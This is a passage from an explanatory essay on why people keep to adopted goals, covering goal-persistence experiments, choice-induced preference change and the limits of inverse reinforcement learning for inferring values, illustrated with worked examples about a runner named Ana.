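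Players in the fishing game may have kept their goal only because they hated to lose their catch. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed that loss in *Building momentum*. Their players collected cat, hat or car tokens, earned ten points for each set of seven matching tokens, and kept their incomplete sets when they switched to another kind. In each block of 30 rounds, one kind was easier to get. For example, an attempt might succeed 80 per cent of the time for cats and 20 per cent for hats or cars. The next block favoured another kind, so players often had a nearly complete set that had become hard to finish.

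Players tended to go on with whichever set was most complete, even when another would have been quicker to finish. They also came back to it after trying something else, which a mere reluctance to switch would not explain. Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value goals by their momentum, by analogy with mass times velocity:

momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress

Suppose a player has five of the seven cats and one of the seven hats, and attempts now succeed 20 per cent of the time for cats and 80 per cent for hats. The hats are the quicker goal, because she can expect to finish them in 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 more rounds, compared with 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 for the cats. But if she follows momentum, she will keep collecting cats, because their momentum is 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the hats' is only 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11. She may persist even longer because she has to learn the success rates from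 experience. If she believes that attempts to collect cats still succeed half the time, she will calculate their momentum as 5/7 × 0.5 = 0.36.

The momentum model fitted people's choices better than several other models, including one of someone who plans ahead but learns the odds badly. A further experiment used sets of four, six and eight tokens. A player with two cats out of four and six cars out of eight needs two more tokens to complete either set, but the cars are 75 per cent complete and the cats only 50. The momentum model again did better than the planning model, which is based only on the number of tokens still missing.

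When the researchers told players the odds in each block, but not which set those odds favoured, players did better but still leaned too far towards the fullest set. This tendency may be more reasonable outside the laboratory. In simulations, following momentum did almost as well as planning when the odds changed gradually, and clearly worse only when they reversed suddenly.

### Six explanations and how to separate them

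Suppose in June, after five months of training, Ana turns down free cello lessons she would enjoy more than running. The table lists six possible explanations, each with a change that should make her more likely to accept.

| Explanation | Why she keeps running | What should make her more willing to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Stopping would waste her training | Having done no training yet |
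| Saved deliberation | Comparing and replanning take effort | An easy comparison and a ready-made plan |
| Shielding from temptation | She has learned to ignore passing attractions | Knowing that the offer's appeal will last |
| Value bonus | Finishing is worth more because it is her goal | An offer large enough to outweigh the bonus |
| Self-presentation | She would look fickle, perhaps even to herself | An audience that would not think less of her |
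| Liking what one chose | Choosing the marathon made it more attractive to her | Somebody else having chosen it for her |

Ana can turn down the cello without valuing the marathon any more than she did in January if her choice is explained by self-presentation or any of the first three explanations. The marathon itself matters more to her only if the explanation is a value bonus or a new liking.

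The sunk cost effect occurs when people let past investments they can't recover influence what they do next. Loss aversion may be responsible, since people who see their past effort as a loss will try hard to recover it. This could help explain why players in the fishing game became more stubborn as their nets filled. But *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a late 2025 review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, points out that people also become attached to goals in which they have invested nothing. The adults who chose between the kittens, for example, had not yet clicked at all.

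The review gives more weight to the effort people save by keeping a goal, since they do not have to consider alternatives or replace one plan with another. The best-known version of this idea is the Rubicon model of the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer, named after the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. The model divides the pursuit of a goal into four phases, with the crossing between the first and the second. Before the crossing, people consider how desirable and feasible a goal is. Afterwards, they plan when, where and how to achieve it, then act, and finally judge the result. On this model, Ana turns down the lessons without weighing them against the marathon.

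Saving effort cannot be the only motive, because people often put a good deal of thought into keeping a goal. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe a cook who finds that the shop has no lasagne sheets and drives to another shop instead of considering a different dinner. People also keep their goals in experiments with simple choices. Comparing 5 clicks with 20 takes almost no effort, and Chu and Schulz's participants could hardly avoid the comparison because they had to answer a direct question about switching.

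Someone who thinks people keep goals to save deliberation could reply, much as Bratman would, that people save effort through a general habit of not reconsidering, which they may follow even when reconsidering would be easy. An experiment could vary how hard the options are to compare. If persistence increases with difficulty, people are probably responding to the effort involved. If it stays the same, they may be following a habit or persisting for a reason unrelated to effort.

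Shielding from temptation protects people from changes in what they want. Many people discount later rewards in a way that makes immediate ones briefly irresistible. A common formula for this, hyperbolic discounting, is

present value = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose Ana can lie in at seven tomorrow, which is worth 6 units, or run and get 10 units of satisfaction at eight, and that k is 1 per hour. At eleven tonight, the lie-in is worth 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 and the run 10 ÷ 10 = 1, so she prefers to run. At seven tomorrow, the lie-in is worth 6 and the run 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so she would rather stay in bed. If she doesn't reopen the question, the reversal does no harm, which is the kind of case Richard Holton had in mind when he defended resolutions.

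There is some evidence that goals suppress temptations. In one study that the review cites, reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a word for a rival attraction, such as "basketball". But nobody would later regret choosing a restaurant that is two steps closer, so shielding can explain the drift experiment only if people ignore harmless alternatives as well as temptations.

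A value bonus differs from all of these, because Ana could consider the cello carefully and still prefer the marathon. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly think that goals can produce rewards of their own. A child who has spent half an hour building a tower may happily knock it down after placing the last block, so the child cannot have been building it just to have a tower. They also borrow the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people join a game for company or exercise but want to win once it has started. Wanting to win gives them something definite to aim at from moment to moment, which a general concern for their health would not.

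Chu and Schulz explain the bonus differently. They suggest that a goal becomes valuable as soon as a person adopts it, because she can use it to decide what to do and think about next, though they call this idea speculative. Any other goal would have the same value once she switched to it, so they need to explain why her current goal keeps an advantage. One answer is that she has already begun to plan for it, but this is close to the explanation that keeping a goal saves deliberation.

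A bonus and a filter on attention should affect people's responses to better offers differently. If the marathon has a fixed bonus, the cello lessons have to be better than before to make Ana switch, but every improvement in them still counts in full. If she is filtering out alternatives, improvements count for less. The fishing game produced signs of both. Players needed a larger advantage before they would switch, which fits a bonus. They also responded less to improvements in the alternatives as their nets filled, which fits a filter. In the dot game, students usually took the new dot when it was much closer, so they had not simply stopped noticing it.

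Cheng and colleagues develop the self-presentation explanation furthest. They suggest that people learned to make their intentions clear because others needed to rely on them, and that they now do so even when alone, as if someone were watching. This would explain people's choices at the crossroads, where taking the path to a single restaurant makes their destination obvious. A computer program guessed people's destinations from their movements sooner than it guessed those of the simulated reward maximisers.

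Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*. They found that people kept to their intentions more strongly in front of others. People committed sooner when an onlooker was present, but later when a second player was playing their own game, and the two players tended to avoid choosing the same destination. An audience therefore affects persistence, but it is harder to show that an imagined audience explains why people persist when alone, because almost any stubbornness could be explained that way. The children in Chu and Schulz's study had a real observer, since they made their choices on a video call with an experimenter.

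### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Choosing a goal may make people like it more, and that alone could lead them to keep it. The idea goes back to 1956, when the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several products, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people could reduce by deciding that they had never liked the rejected product much.

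Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this method can find a change where there is none. Suppose 100 people rate two posters on a ten-point scale, and their tastes never change. For half of them, an accurate rating would be 6 for the first poster and 4 for the second, and for the other half it would be the reverse. Their first ratings are slightly inaccurate, so all 100 give both posters a 5. The experimenter sees a tie and asks each person to choose one. Their choices are imperfect too, but 75 people pick the poster they truly prefer.

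If everyone's second ratings are accurate, the chosen posters now average (75 × 6 + 25 × 4) ÷ 100 = 5.5, and the rejected ones average 4.5. This one-point gap reflects preferences that people already had but that didn't show up in their first ratings, though it can look as if choosing changed their taste. One remedy is to have a second group rate the posters twice *before* choosing. Their choice can't have affected either rating, so any spreading in this group is an artefact, and only the extra spreading in the first group counts as a real change.

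In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect, although it holds in a particular case. The artefact can therefore occur, but showing that it always does would require a correct general proof. To find out whether any effect remains without the artefact, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to avoid it in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

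Johansson and colleagues (2013) had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then misled some of them about which one they had picked. These people were later more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. Their earlier tastes cannot explain this, since they had preferred the other faces. Their belief that they had chosen these faces seems to have caused the change.

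One experiment in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* found no evidence that choosing changed people's preferences when they had to compare the items directly. The pooled evidence counts for more than a single negative result, but the effect may depend on how researchers measure preferences. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, a series of seven experiments with 189 infants, suggests that the effect begins before children can talk. If so, it probably does not require much concern about looking consistent.

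These experiments concern faces and products, not goals that take work, so they offer only indirect evidence about Ana. If choosing the marathon made her like it more, the causal reading would be correct for that part of the change. She could start liking it more on the first evening, and unlike a value bonus that depends on having the goal, this effect could last after she gave up the race.

### How people give up goals

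The fishing game gives some idea of what prompts people to abandon a goal. A player catching crabs might have reason to switch because crabs had become scarce, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or because octopuses had become plentiful, which they call temptation. Early on, both made players more likely to switch. Both had less influence as the net filled, but the influence of temptation weakened faster. Similarly, signals in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, continued to reflect the value of the current animal but gradually stopped reflecting the value of the best alternative.

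Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people keep checking whether their present goal is going well enough and mostly don't evaluate the alternatives. They compare this to an animal feeding in a berry patch, which can decide when to leave by comparing what it finds there with a remembered average, without inspecting every other patch. Similarly, Ana might ignore the offer of cello lessons but reconsider the marathon if her times stopped improving for a month. This would also solve the Rubicon model's main problem, which is that it implies people who have stopped evaluating their goals can never abandon them.

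The pattern somewhat resembles Cohen and Levesque's rule that an agent may drop a goal when it becomes impossible, but not just because a better option appears. People are more flexible. They sometimes give in to temptation, and they often give up on goals that are going badly but still achievable.

In everyday life, giving up too soon may be as common a problem as persisting too long. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains (2025)* followed American adults for a year after they made New Year's resolutions. Most had chosen their resolutions as a means to something else, but how rewarding they found the pursuit itself was a better predictor of whether they kept going. The researchers found the same among adults in China, and in a further study they increased adherence by making the pursuit itself more rewarding. So if Ana took up running for her health, enjoying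 the runs may do more to keep her going than remembering the health benefits.

Being able to let go of goals also seems to be good for people. The review describes a meta-analysis in which people who found it easier to let go reported less stress and fewer negative feelings. These are correlations, though, and people under less stress may find it easier to let go. Among people at risk of depression, those who let go more easily had more symptoms. Depression may itself make people give up too readily, even on goals they could have reached.

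Persistence can also come from a lack of motivation, because stopping takes initiative. In another study that Holton, Niv and O'Reilly discuss, more apathetic people were more likely to continue a sequence of actions past the point where they should have stopped. If Ana were still running in September only because she had never got round to quitting, her training would be poor evidence that the marathon mattered to her.

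## What standard methods infer from a committed person

If Ana keeps running because of inertia, a standard value learner will infer from her persistence that she values the marathon highly. Cheng and colleagues' restaurant game is simple enough to show how large this mistake can be.

### A preference she never had

Suppose Ana plays a version of the game. She likes restaurants A and B equally, they start out equally far away, and each step lowers her utility by 1 unit. She sets out for A, but a drift pushes her back and leaves A two steps farther away than B. She still heads for A with probability 0.7, the proportion of students who did so in the experiment.

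A learner that assumes a fixed reward function watches many such moments, but does not see how each journey began. It knows what steps cost and uses the noisy-choice formula with β set to 1. If ΔR is how much more A is worth to Ana than B, the learner has to solve

σ(ΔR − 2) = 0.7

The log-odds of 0.7 are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so ΔR is about 2.85. The learner infers that Ana would walk almost three extra steps to eat at A, although she was indifferent when she set out.

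A different β would not correct this. If the two meals were worth the same, someone who pursued reward noisily would choose the farther restaurant at most half the time, and 12 per cent of the time when β is 1. To explain 70 per cent, the learner must infer, for any positive β, that the meal at A is worth over two steps more than the other. The estimated difference is 2.42 when β is 2 and 3.69 when β is 0.5.

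Another learner assumes that the meals are worth the same, but that setting out for a restaurant adds a commitment bonus of 2.85 to that restaurant in Ana's later choices. This gives σ(2.85 − 2), which is again 0.7, so it fits equally well. A preference of 1 for A and a bonus of 1.85 would fit too, because these observations determine only the sum of the preference and the bonus.

The table shows the probability that Ana heads for A according to each account.

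| Situation | Fixed reward, with A worth 2.85 more | Equal rewards, with a commitment bonus of 2.85 |
|---|---|---|
| She set out for A, which is now two steps farther than B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| She set out for A, which is now four steps farther than B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| She is starting afresh, at equal distances | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| She set out for B, which is now two steps farther than A | 0.99 | 0.30 |

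Watching Ana after larger or smaller drifts away from A would therefore not help tell the accounts apart, because they differ only when she has not yet set out or has set out for B. The difference matters if the learner controls a robot that takes Ana to dinner. Using the fixed-reward estimate, the robot would carry her two steps past B to a meal she likes no better than the one at B.

Suppose the learner gives the two accounts equal probability and then sees Ana start afresh three times, going to A, then B, then A. The fixed-reward account gives this sequence a probability of 0.945 × 0.055 × 0.945, or about 0.049. The commitment account gives it 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. The probability of the commitment account therefore rises to

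0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.049) ≈ 0.72

All the evidence that Ana has no prior preference comes from her trip to B, which is about nine times as likely if she has none as it is on the fixed-reward account. Each trip to A is nearly twice as likely on the fixed-reward account, so it slightly favors that account.

Each round of the game starts afresh, so a learner that also recorded Ana's first steps would soon detect its mistake. Fresh starts are much rarer outside games. Ana chose between the marathon and the cello once, and all of the learner's data from February comes after that choice.

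Even fresh starts allow another explanation, which is that Ana may prefer A on some days and B on others. If the preference is worth about 3 units on any given day, then even without any commitment she will set out for each restaurant half the time and persist after a drift about 70 per cent of the time. Economists' models of choice include passing tastes that an observer cannot see. But as Rawat and Rust explain, the usual versions assume that these tastes are independent from one moment to the next, mainly because this makes the calculations manageable. A model with that assumption cannot represent a taste for A that lasts all evening.

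### Why behaviour cannot reveal both reward and planning

Some of this ambiguity would disappear if the learner could watch Ana in enough different situations. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial way to fit any behaviour perfectly, by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. After the drift, this gives −0.36 for heading to A and −1.20 for heading to B. The fit is exact, but the difference of 0.85 includes the effect of the extra steps, so the learner would wrongly predict that Ana picks A 70 per cent of the time at equal distances. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that observing someone in two environments that work differently enough can determine her rewards up to a constant.

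That proof assumes that the learner knows how the person turns rewards into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

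Even then, every possible reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. Ana may want nothing and be built to walk as she does. She may value each move only because it is the move she makes, and choose perfectly rationally. Or she may prefer B by 2.85, enjoy every step, and always try to get as little as possible of what she wants. This last explanation gives the same probabilities as the fixed-reward account in every row of the table, so no fresh start could count against it.

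Even if the learner prefers simple explanations, as scientists do, it cannot tell whether Ana likes good dinners or hates them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. A program containing the correct reward function and planner produces Ana's behaviour when run, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour alone. The explanation on which she wants nothing needs only a program for her behaviour and a few extra lines, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. A program in which Ana pursues the opposite of what she wants is almost as short as the correct one, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

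They also conjecture, from an informal argument, that the correct explanation is probably much longer than these absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

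People nevertheless judge one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think a learner needs some too. One could assume, for instance, that the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win, and could then work out what the servers believed about their chances with different serves. Cheng and colleagues told students to use as few steps as possible, so by the standard of the task, persisting after the drift was a mistake. The students may not have seen it that way, since they may have cared about something besides the instructions.

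How damaging the result is in practice depends on whether the necessary assumptions are controversial. It is uncontroversial to assume that Ana isn't trying to spoil her own evening, but the commitment bonus can reasonably be understood in two ways. Eating at A may have become worth 2.85 units more to Ana because it is now her goal, in which case the bonus is an adopted value and belongs in the reward function. Or both meals may be worth what they always were, and having set out makes her reluctant to reconsider, in which case the bonus belongs in the planner. Both versions give exactly the probabilities in the right-hand column of the table, and their probabilities also match for every other distance and sequence of journeys.

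If a robot can take Ana to either restaurant, the better choice depends on whether the bonus is part of what she values. If it is, taking her to B leaves her 0.85 units worse off, because she loses 2.85 units and saves two steps. If the bonus is only a feature of her planning, taking her to A wastes two steps. Deciding which is true requires a normative assumption that philosophers dispute. Bratman would explain her persistence by the benefits of not reconsidering, whereas on Chang's view a commitment can give her a new reason to go to A if the restaurants are on a par.

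Evidence from inside a person might help where behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player called Alice who holds such a strong hand that Bob can beat her only with four tens. If she stays in the game, she may want his money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has them. These opposite motives lead to the same action, but anyone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell them apart. We could similarly check whether Ana compared the restaurants after the drift or never considered B. But this works only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is easy when a programmer has labelled them and hard in a brain.

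### How much a wrong model of the person matters

A learner might still do well enough with a model that is only roughly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) offer some support for this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They find that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations there could be a person who differs from the learner's model by a tiny amount but whose reward the learner would get badly wrong. But to construct such a person, they had to distort her behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to record, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

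Their good news is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error measures how far its predictions are from what the person actually does, averaged over the situations she encounters. The number c is larger when different rewards lead to more clearly different choices. The limit holds only under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to switch to vanilla. Some simple navigation problems break this condition.

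They tested the idea with simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over events, or who were still learning to land a spacecraft in a computer game. They also collected landings from 10 real people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. In all cases, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model matched the person's real behaviour more closely.

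Because the formula takes an average, the estimate for Ana depends on which of her choices are recorded. Suppose nine in ten are fresh starts, split evenly between the restaurants, and the rest come after a drift away from A. A fixed-reward learner fitted to all of them will make only a small mistake, estimating that A is worth 0.25 more than B. If nine in ten come after a drift, the estimate is 2.63. Ignoring commitment therefore does little harm when commitment seldom affects the choices the learner observes. But a learner that observes adults in daily life will mostly see them pursuing goals they have already adopted.

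Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the learner draws faulty conclusions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they examined how large the errors can be. In their analysis, a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards, but even a small error in the discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count, can be disastrous.

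Suppose a learner assumes that a reward loses 1 per cent of its value to Ana for each step she has to wait. One possible reward function adds 990 units when she reaches a certain street corner and subtracts 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. When she arrives, the later loss counts as 990, so it cancels the gain and the two have no effect on her choices. The learner therefore cannot rule this function out. But if the true figure is 2 per cent, the loss counts as only 980. Someone who really had these rewards would gain 10 units from each visit to the corner, far more than the choice of restaurant is worth to her. The gain and loss could be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in the discount rate can hide an enormous error in the reward.

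Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal, even though the person's preferences stay the same. If the rewards are very small, reversing their signs reverses her preferences but hardly changes the numbers. Skalse and Abate instead use a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. On this scale, a tiny mistake about the discount rate or about how actions affect the world can produce an error of 0.5, which means that the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the real one.

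These worst cases show that a learner can fail, not that it usually will. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one of their negative results, about small changes in the observed behaviour, relies on reward functions that are very close to zero, which they expect to be uncommon. A learner could also avoid some of the trouble by considering fewer reward functions, as long as the right one was still among them. Much of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues arises because Hong and colleagues assume that the observations single out one reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate ask what can go wrong when the observations don't.

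Neither analysis fits a committed person very well. Both assume that what someone does depends only on her present situation, but Ana may stand at the same spot on two evenings and walk in different directions because she set out for different restaurants. Counting "has set out for A" as part of her situation restores the assumption, but the learner must then decide whether having set out for A changes how much she values A or only how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that the learner cannot determine this from her behaviour.

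Later work allows for more complicated people but has the same difficulty. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers someone whose behaviour fits a slightly mistaken version of her real reward function. If the same mistaken version explains her behaviour in every environment, the reward the learner infers will carry over to new environments about as well as her own behaviour does. Ana doesn't meet this condition, because after a drift she behaves as if A were worth 2.85 more, but on a fresh start she behaves as if it were worth nothing extra.

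*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. It assumes that the viewer's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, eventually shrinks to zero. A value learner can then do well by treating her latest choice as the best one. But it may not discover how much she values the other options, because once she has settled on thrillers, her choices give little information about comedies.

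This approach builds in the revealing reading, since it assumes there is one true reward function for the person to discover. If the restaurants are really worth the same, Ana wastes two steps 70 per cent of the times the drift pushes her back. Her average loss is then 1.4 steps per push and never shrinks, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. If the bonus is part of her reward, she loses much less, about 0.26 units per push. How close she is to behaving optimally therefore depends on whether the bonus is part of her reward, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

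Another approach is to treat some of a person's choices as better evidence than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that watches people demonstrate a task, then asks for more demonstrations of whatever they seem to have neglected. It uses a separate β for each set of demonstrations, because people probably paid less attention to some features the first time. A learner could likewise use one β for Ana's choices before she adopts a goal and another for her choices afterward. But the method uses the same reward function for both sets, so applying it to Ana would assume that adopting the goal did not change her values.

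*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β in preference models vary with the response a person is judging, so the learner need not discount everything she says about a question that invites bias. This would work less well for commitment, because no amount of random error can explain why Ana chooses the farther restaurant more than half the time.

### Evidence that would help

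A learner can infer more if someone arranges for it to see particular choices, most usefully those a person makes before she adopts her goal. If Ana would already have picked A 95 per cent of the time before setting out, the revealing reading is correct and the fixed-reward estimate is about right. If she would have picked it half the time, something changed when she set out. Asking her just before each journey would also detect tastes that vary from day to day. But comparing her choices before and after she sets out cannot show whether her values or her planning changed, or whether the goal caused a new value or having the goal is part of that value.

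Asking Ana early to choose may itself make her settle on A. Small preferences are also easy to miss, as they were in the early experiments on whether choosing something makes people like it more. A few choices are enough to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.95, but reliably distinguishing 0.5 from 0.55 would take several hundred. Tossing a coin to decide where Ana heads would prevent her tastes from influencing the destination, but she might not commit to one she hadn't chosen.

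Removing the reason for a goal provides a different kind of evidence. Suppose Ana is two steps from A when she learns that it has closed and she can't eat there. She can stop where she is. If only the meal mattered to her, she would walk on with a probability of σ(−2), or 12 per cent. If she also has a bonus of 2.85 for finishing what she started, the probability is 70 per cent. Walking on would therefore be good evidence that something besides the meal keeps her going, whether a value she places on finishing or a habit of not reconsidering. Stopping would be less informative, because her commitment may have been real but depended on the meal, just as her training may depend on her brother's taking part.

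The learner could also compare the effects of improving B and worsening A. If A has a fixed bonus, either change, by 1 unit, should reduce Ana's probability of heading for A from 70 to 46 per cent. If she is instead filtering out B, so that improvements to it count only half as much, improving B by 1 unit should reduce the probability only to 59 per cent, an imbalance like the one in the fishing game.

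A filter on attention sounds like a feature of planning, but a defender of adopted values could reply that B's attractions really matter less to Ana once she has chosen A. People who fall in love often lose interest in others, and we don't usually think this is a mistake. To choose between these descriptions, the learner needs a view about whether Ana would be better off noticing what B offers.

The remaining possibility is to ask Ana, since her answers can provide information that watching her walk cannot. She can say whether she liked A better before she set out, and whether she would still choose it after comparing the two restaurants carefully. If she considers B, understands that it is closer, and still wants to go to A, her persistence is harder to explain as a failure to reconsider. If she says she hadn't thought about B, an adopted value becomes a less likely explanation.

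But her answers are still behaviour, and the learner has to assume something about how they relate to what she values. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, the author observes that relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go means assuming that they may be mistaken about everything else but not about that. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If Ana says on Monday that she is glad she stuck with A and on Tuesday that she should have gone to B, the learner has to decide which answer is the mistake.

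## How a learner could represent adopted goals

A learner with a single reward function cannot represent that Ana has adopted the marathon as a goal. The obvious remedy is to add her current goal as a second unknown. Researchers have built several models that include something like a goal, mostly to study animals or instruct robots. A small model of Ana's case helps show what each one leaves out, which is usually the reason for adopting the goal.

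### A small model with a goal in it

Suppose Ana spends each Sunday morning either running or playing a borrowed cello. Her underlying reward function, R₀, gives the worth of each activity apart from any goal. In January, each is worth 2 units.

The learner also needs a variable g for the goal she currently has, which it can't observe. Here g can be the marathon, the cello or nothing. When Ana takes on a goal, she chooses between the marathon and the cello according to

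P(g) ∝ exp(βV₀(g))

where V₀(g) is the total underlying reward she can expect from pursuing g. This is the noisy-choice formula applied to goals instead of actions. Both goals promise her the same, so she is equally likely to adopt either. If the marathon promised one unit more, perhaps because it would do more for her health, she would adopt it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1.

While she has a goal, the worth of an activity a is

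R(a) = R₀(a) + κ × progress towards g

where κ is how much a unit of progress is worth to her because the goal is hers. Suppose κ is 1.5 and each run brings her one unit closer to the marathon. A run is now worth 3.5 and the cello still 2, so she runs on 82 per cent of Sundays. Lost progress has to count as negative, or the model would predict that Ana lets her fitness lapse so that she can enjoy regaining it. (A model of her four-hour target would replace κ × progress with a value function that jumps at the goal.)

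The model also needs a rule for when to give up a goal. Ana drops hers when a morning spent on it is worth less than a threshold θ, here 1 unit. As with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, she keeps it even when a better option comes along, because the rule depends only on the value of working on the goal. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) similarly defines commitment in terms of behaviour, as an intention score that stays high until the agent believes it has achieved the goal or no longer can.

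The table follows Ana through one year in which things go badly.

| Time | Worth of a run | Worth of the cello | Goal | Chance that she runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | 2 | 2 | None | 50% |
| February | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 | Marathon | 82% |
| June, with free cello lessons | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 3 | Marathon | 62% |
| August, with a sore tendon | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, then 0.5 | 2 | Marathon, then none | 18% |
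| November, with the tendon healed | 2 | 2 | None | 50% |

In June, she skips some Sunday runs for the lessons, but she keeps the goal because a run is still worth far more than the threshold. Without the goal, she would have run on only 27 per cent of Sundays. In August, running hurts and gives her only a fifth as much progress. A run is then worth 0.8, which is below the threshold, so she gives up the marathon and the bonus disappears.

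The learner sees only how Ana spends her Sundays and what her circumstances are. It has to work backwards to everything else:

P(R₀, κ, θ, g | choices) ∝ P(R₀, κ, θ) × P(g | R₀, κ, θ) × P(choices | R₀, κ, g)

Here g stands for the whole history of goals Ana has adopted and dropped. Part of the inference is easy if the learner knows R₀ and κ, and knows that she has adopted one of the two goals. Each run then multiplies the odds in favour of the marathon by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, so after three runs the learner can be 99 per cent sure that the marathon is her goal.

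If the learner doesn't know R₀ and κ, it also has to observe Ana without a goal, just as it had to observe her starting afresh in the restaurant game. If she already ran on 82 per cent of Sundays before adopting the goal, it should set κ to zero (the revealing reading). If she ran on half of Sundays before adopting the goal and on half in November, when she no longer had it, the learner should set κ to 1.5, because the extra worth came and went with the goal (the constitutive reading). We can represent the causal reading by letting each run add a little to R₀, in which case she might still run on 82 per cent of Sundays in November without a goal.

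Suppose she runs on five of the ten Sundays after her tendon heals. That result is about 13 times as likely if the extra worth has gone as if it has stayed. It doesn't establish that κ measures something she valued, since a mere reluctance to reconsider would produce the same choices.

### Rewards that change over time

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with mice. In one experiment, ten thirsty mice spent seven hours roaming a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and dead ends. They could drink at one dead end, but at most once every 90 seconds, so they repeatedly went to the water and then left. A single reward function would make water equally attractive the whole time.

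Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward vary by combining a few "goal maps", each of which gives every place in the maze a fixed number:

r(s, t) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

Here u₁(s) is the worth of place s on the first map, and α₁(t) is that map's weight at time t. The method takes a set of similar journeys and alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights until neither changes much. From 200 journeys by the thirsty mice, it recovered one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at the entrance, which served as home. Water was worth more for about the first six seconds, and then home was. For mice that were not thirsty, it found a home map and a map that favoured exploring. In both groups, it predicted new journeys much better than methods with a fixed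 reward.

Ashwood and colleagues had thirst and tiredness in mind, which change gradually, so their method lets the weights change only gradually too. But Ana made her decision in one evening. In one of their simulations, a weight typically changed by about 0.09 per step, so a jump of 1.5 in one step would be about 17 times as large. The method would spread Ana's decision over many steps and miss the moment she adopted the goal.

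*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces gradual change with sudden switches between reward functions. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, extended this approach by letting the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is, and the reward depend on where it has just been. Their method recovered water, home and explore modes from 238 stretches of movement in the same labyrinth, each 500 steps long. In the explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse at the water was higher for leaving (1.0) than for staying (0.4), which makes sense when it has just had a drink. In a simulation with known rewards, only the version with both additions recovered them accurately.

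This partly explains why a goal changes. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse far from the water has probably been away long enough to be thirsty again. But the method learns how often switches happen in each place, without relating them to the reward expected from the new mode. If the marathon became twice as attractive to Ana, a switching model would not predict that she was more likely to adopt it.

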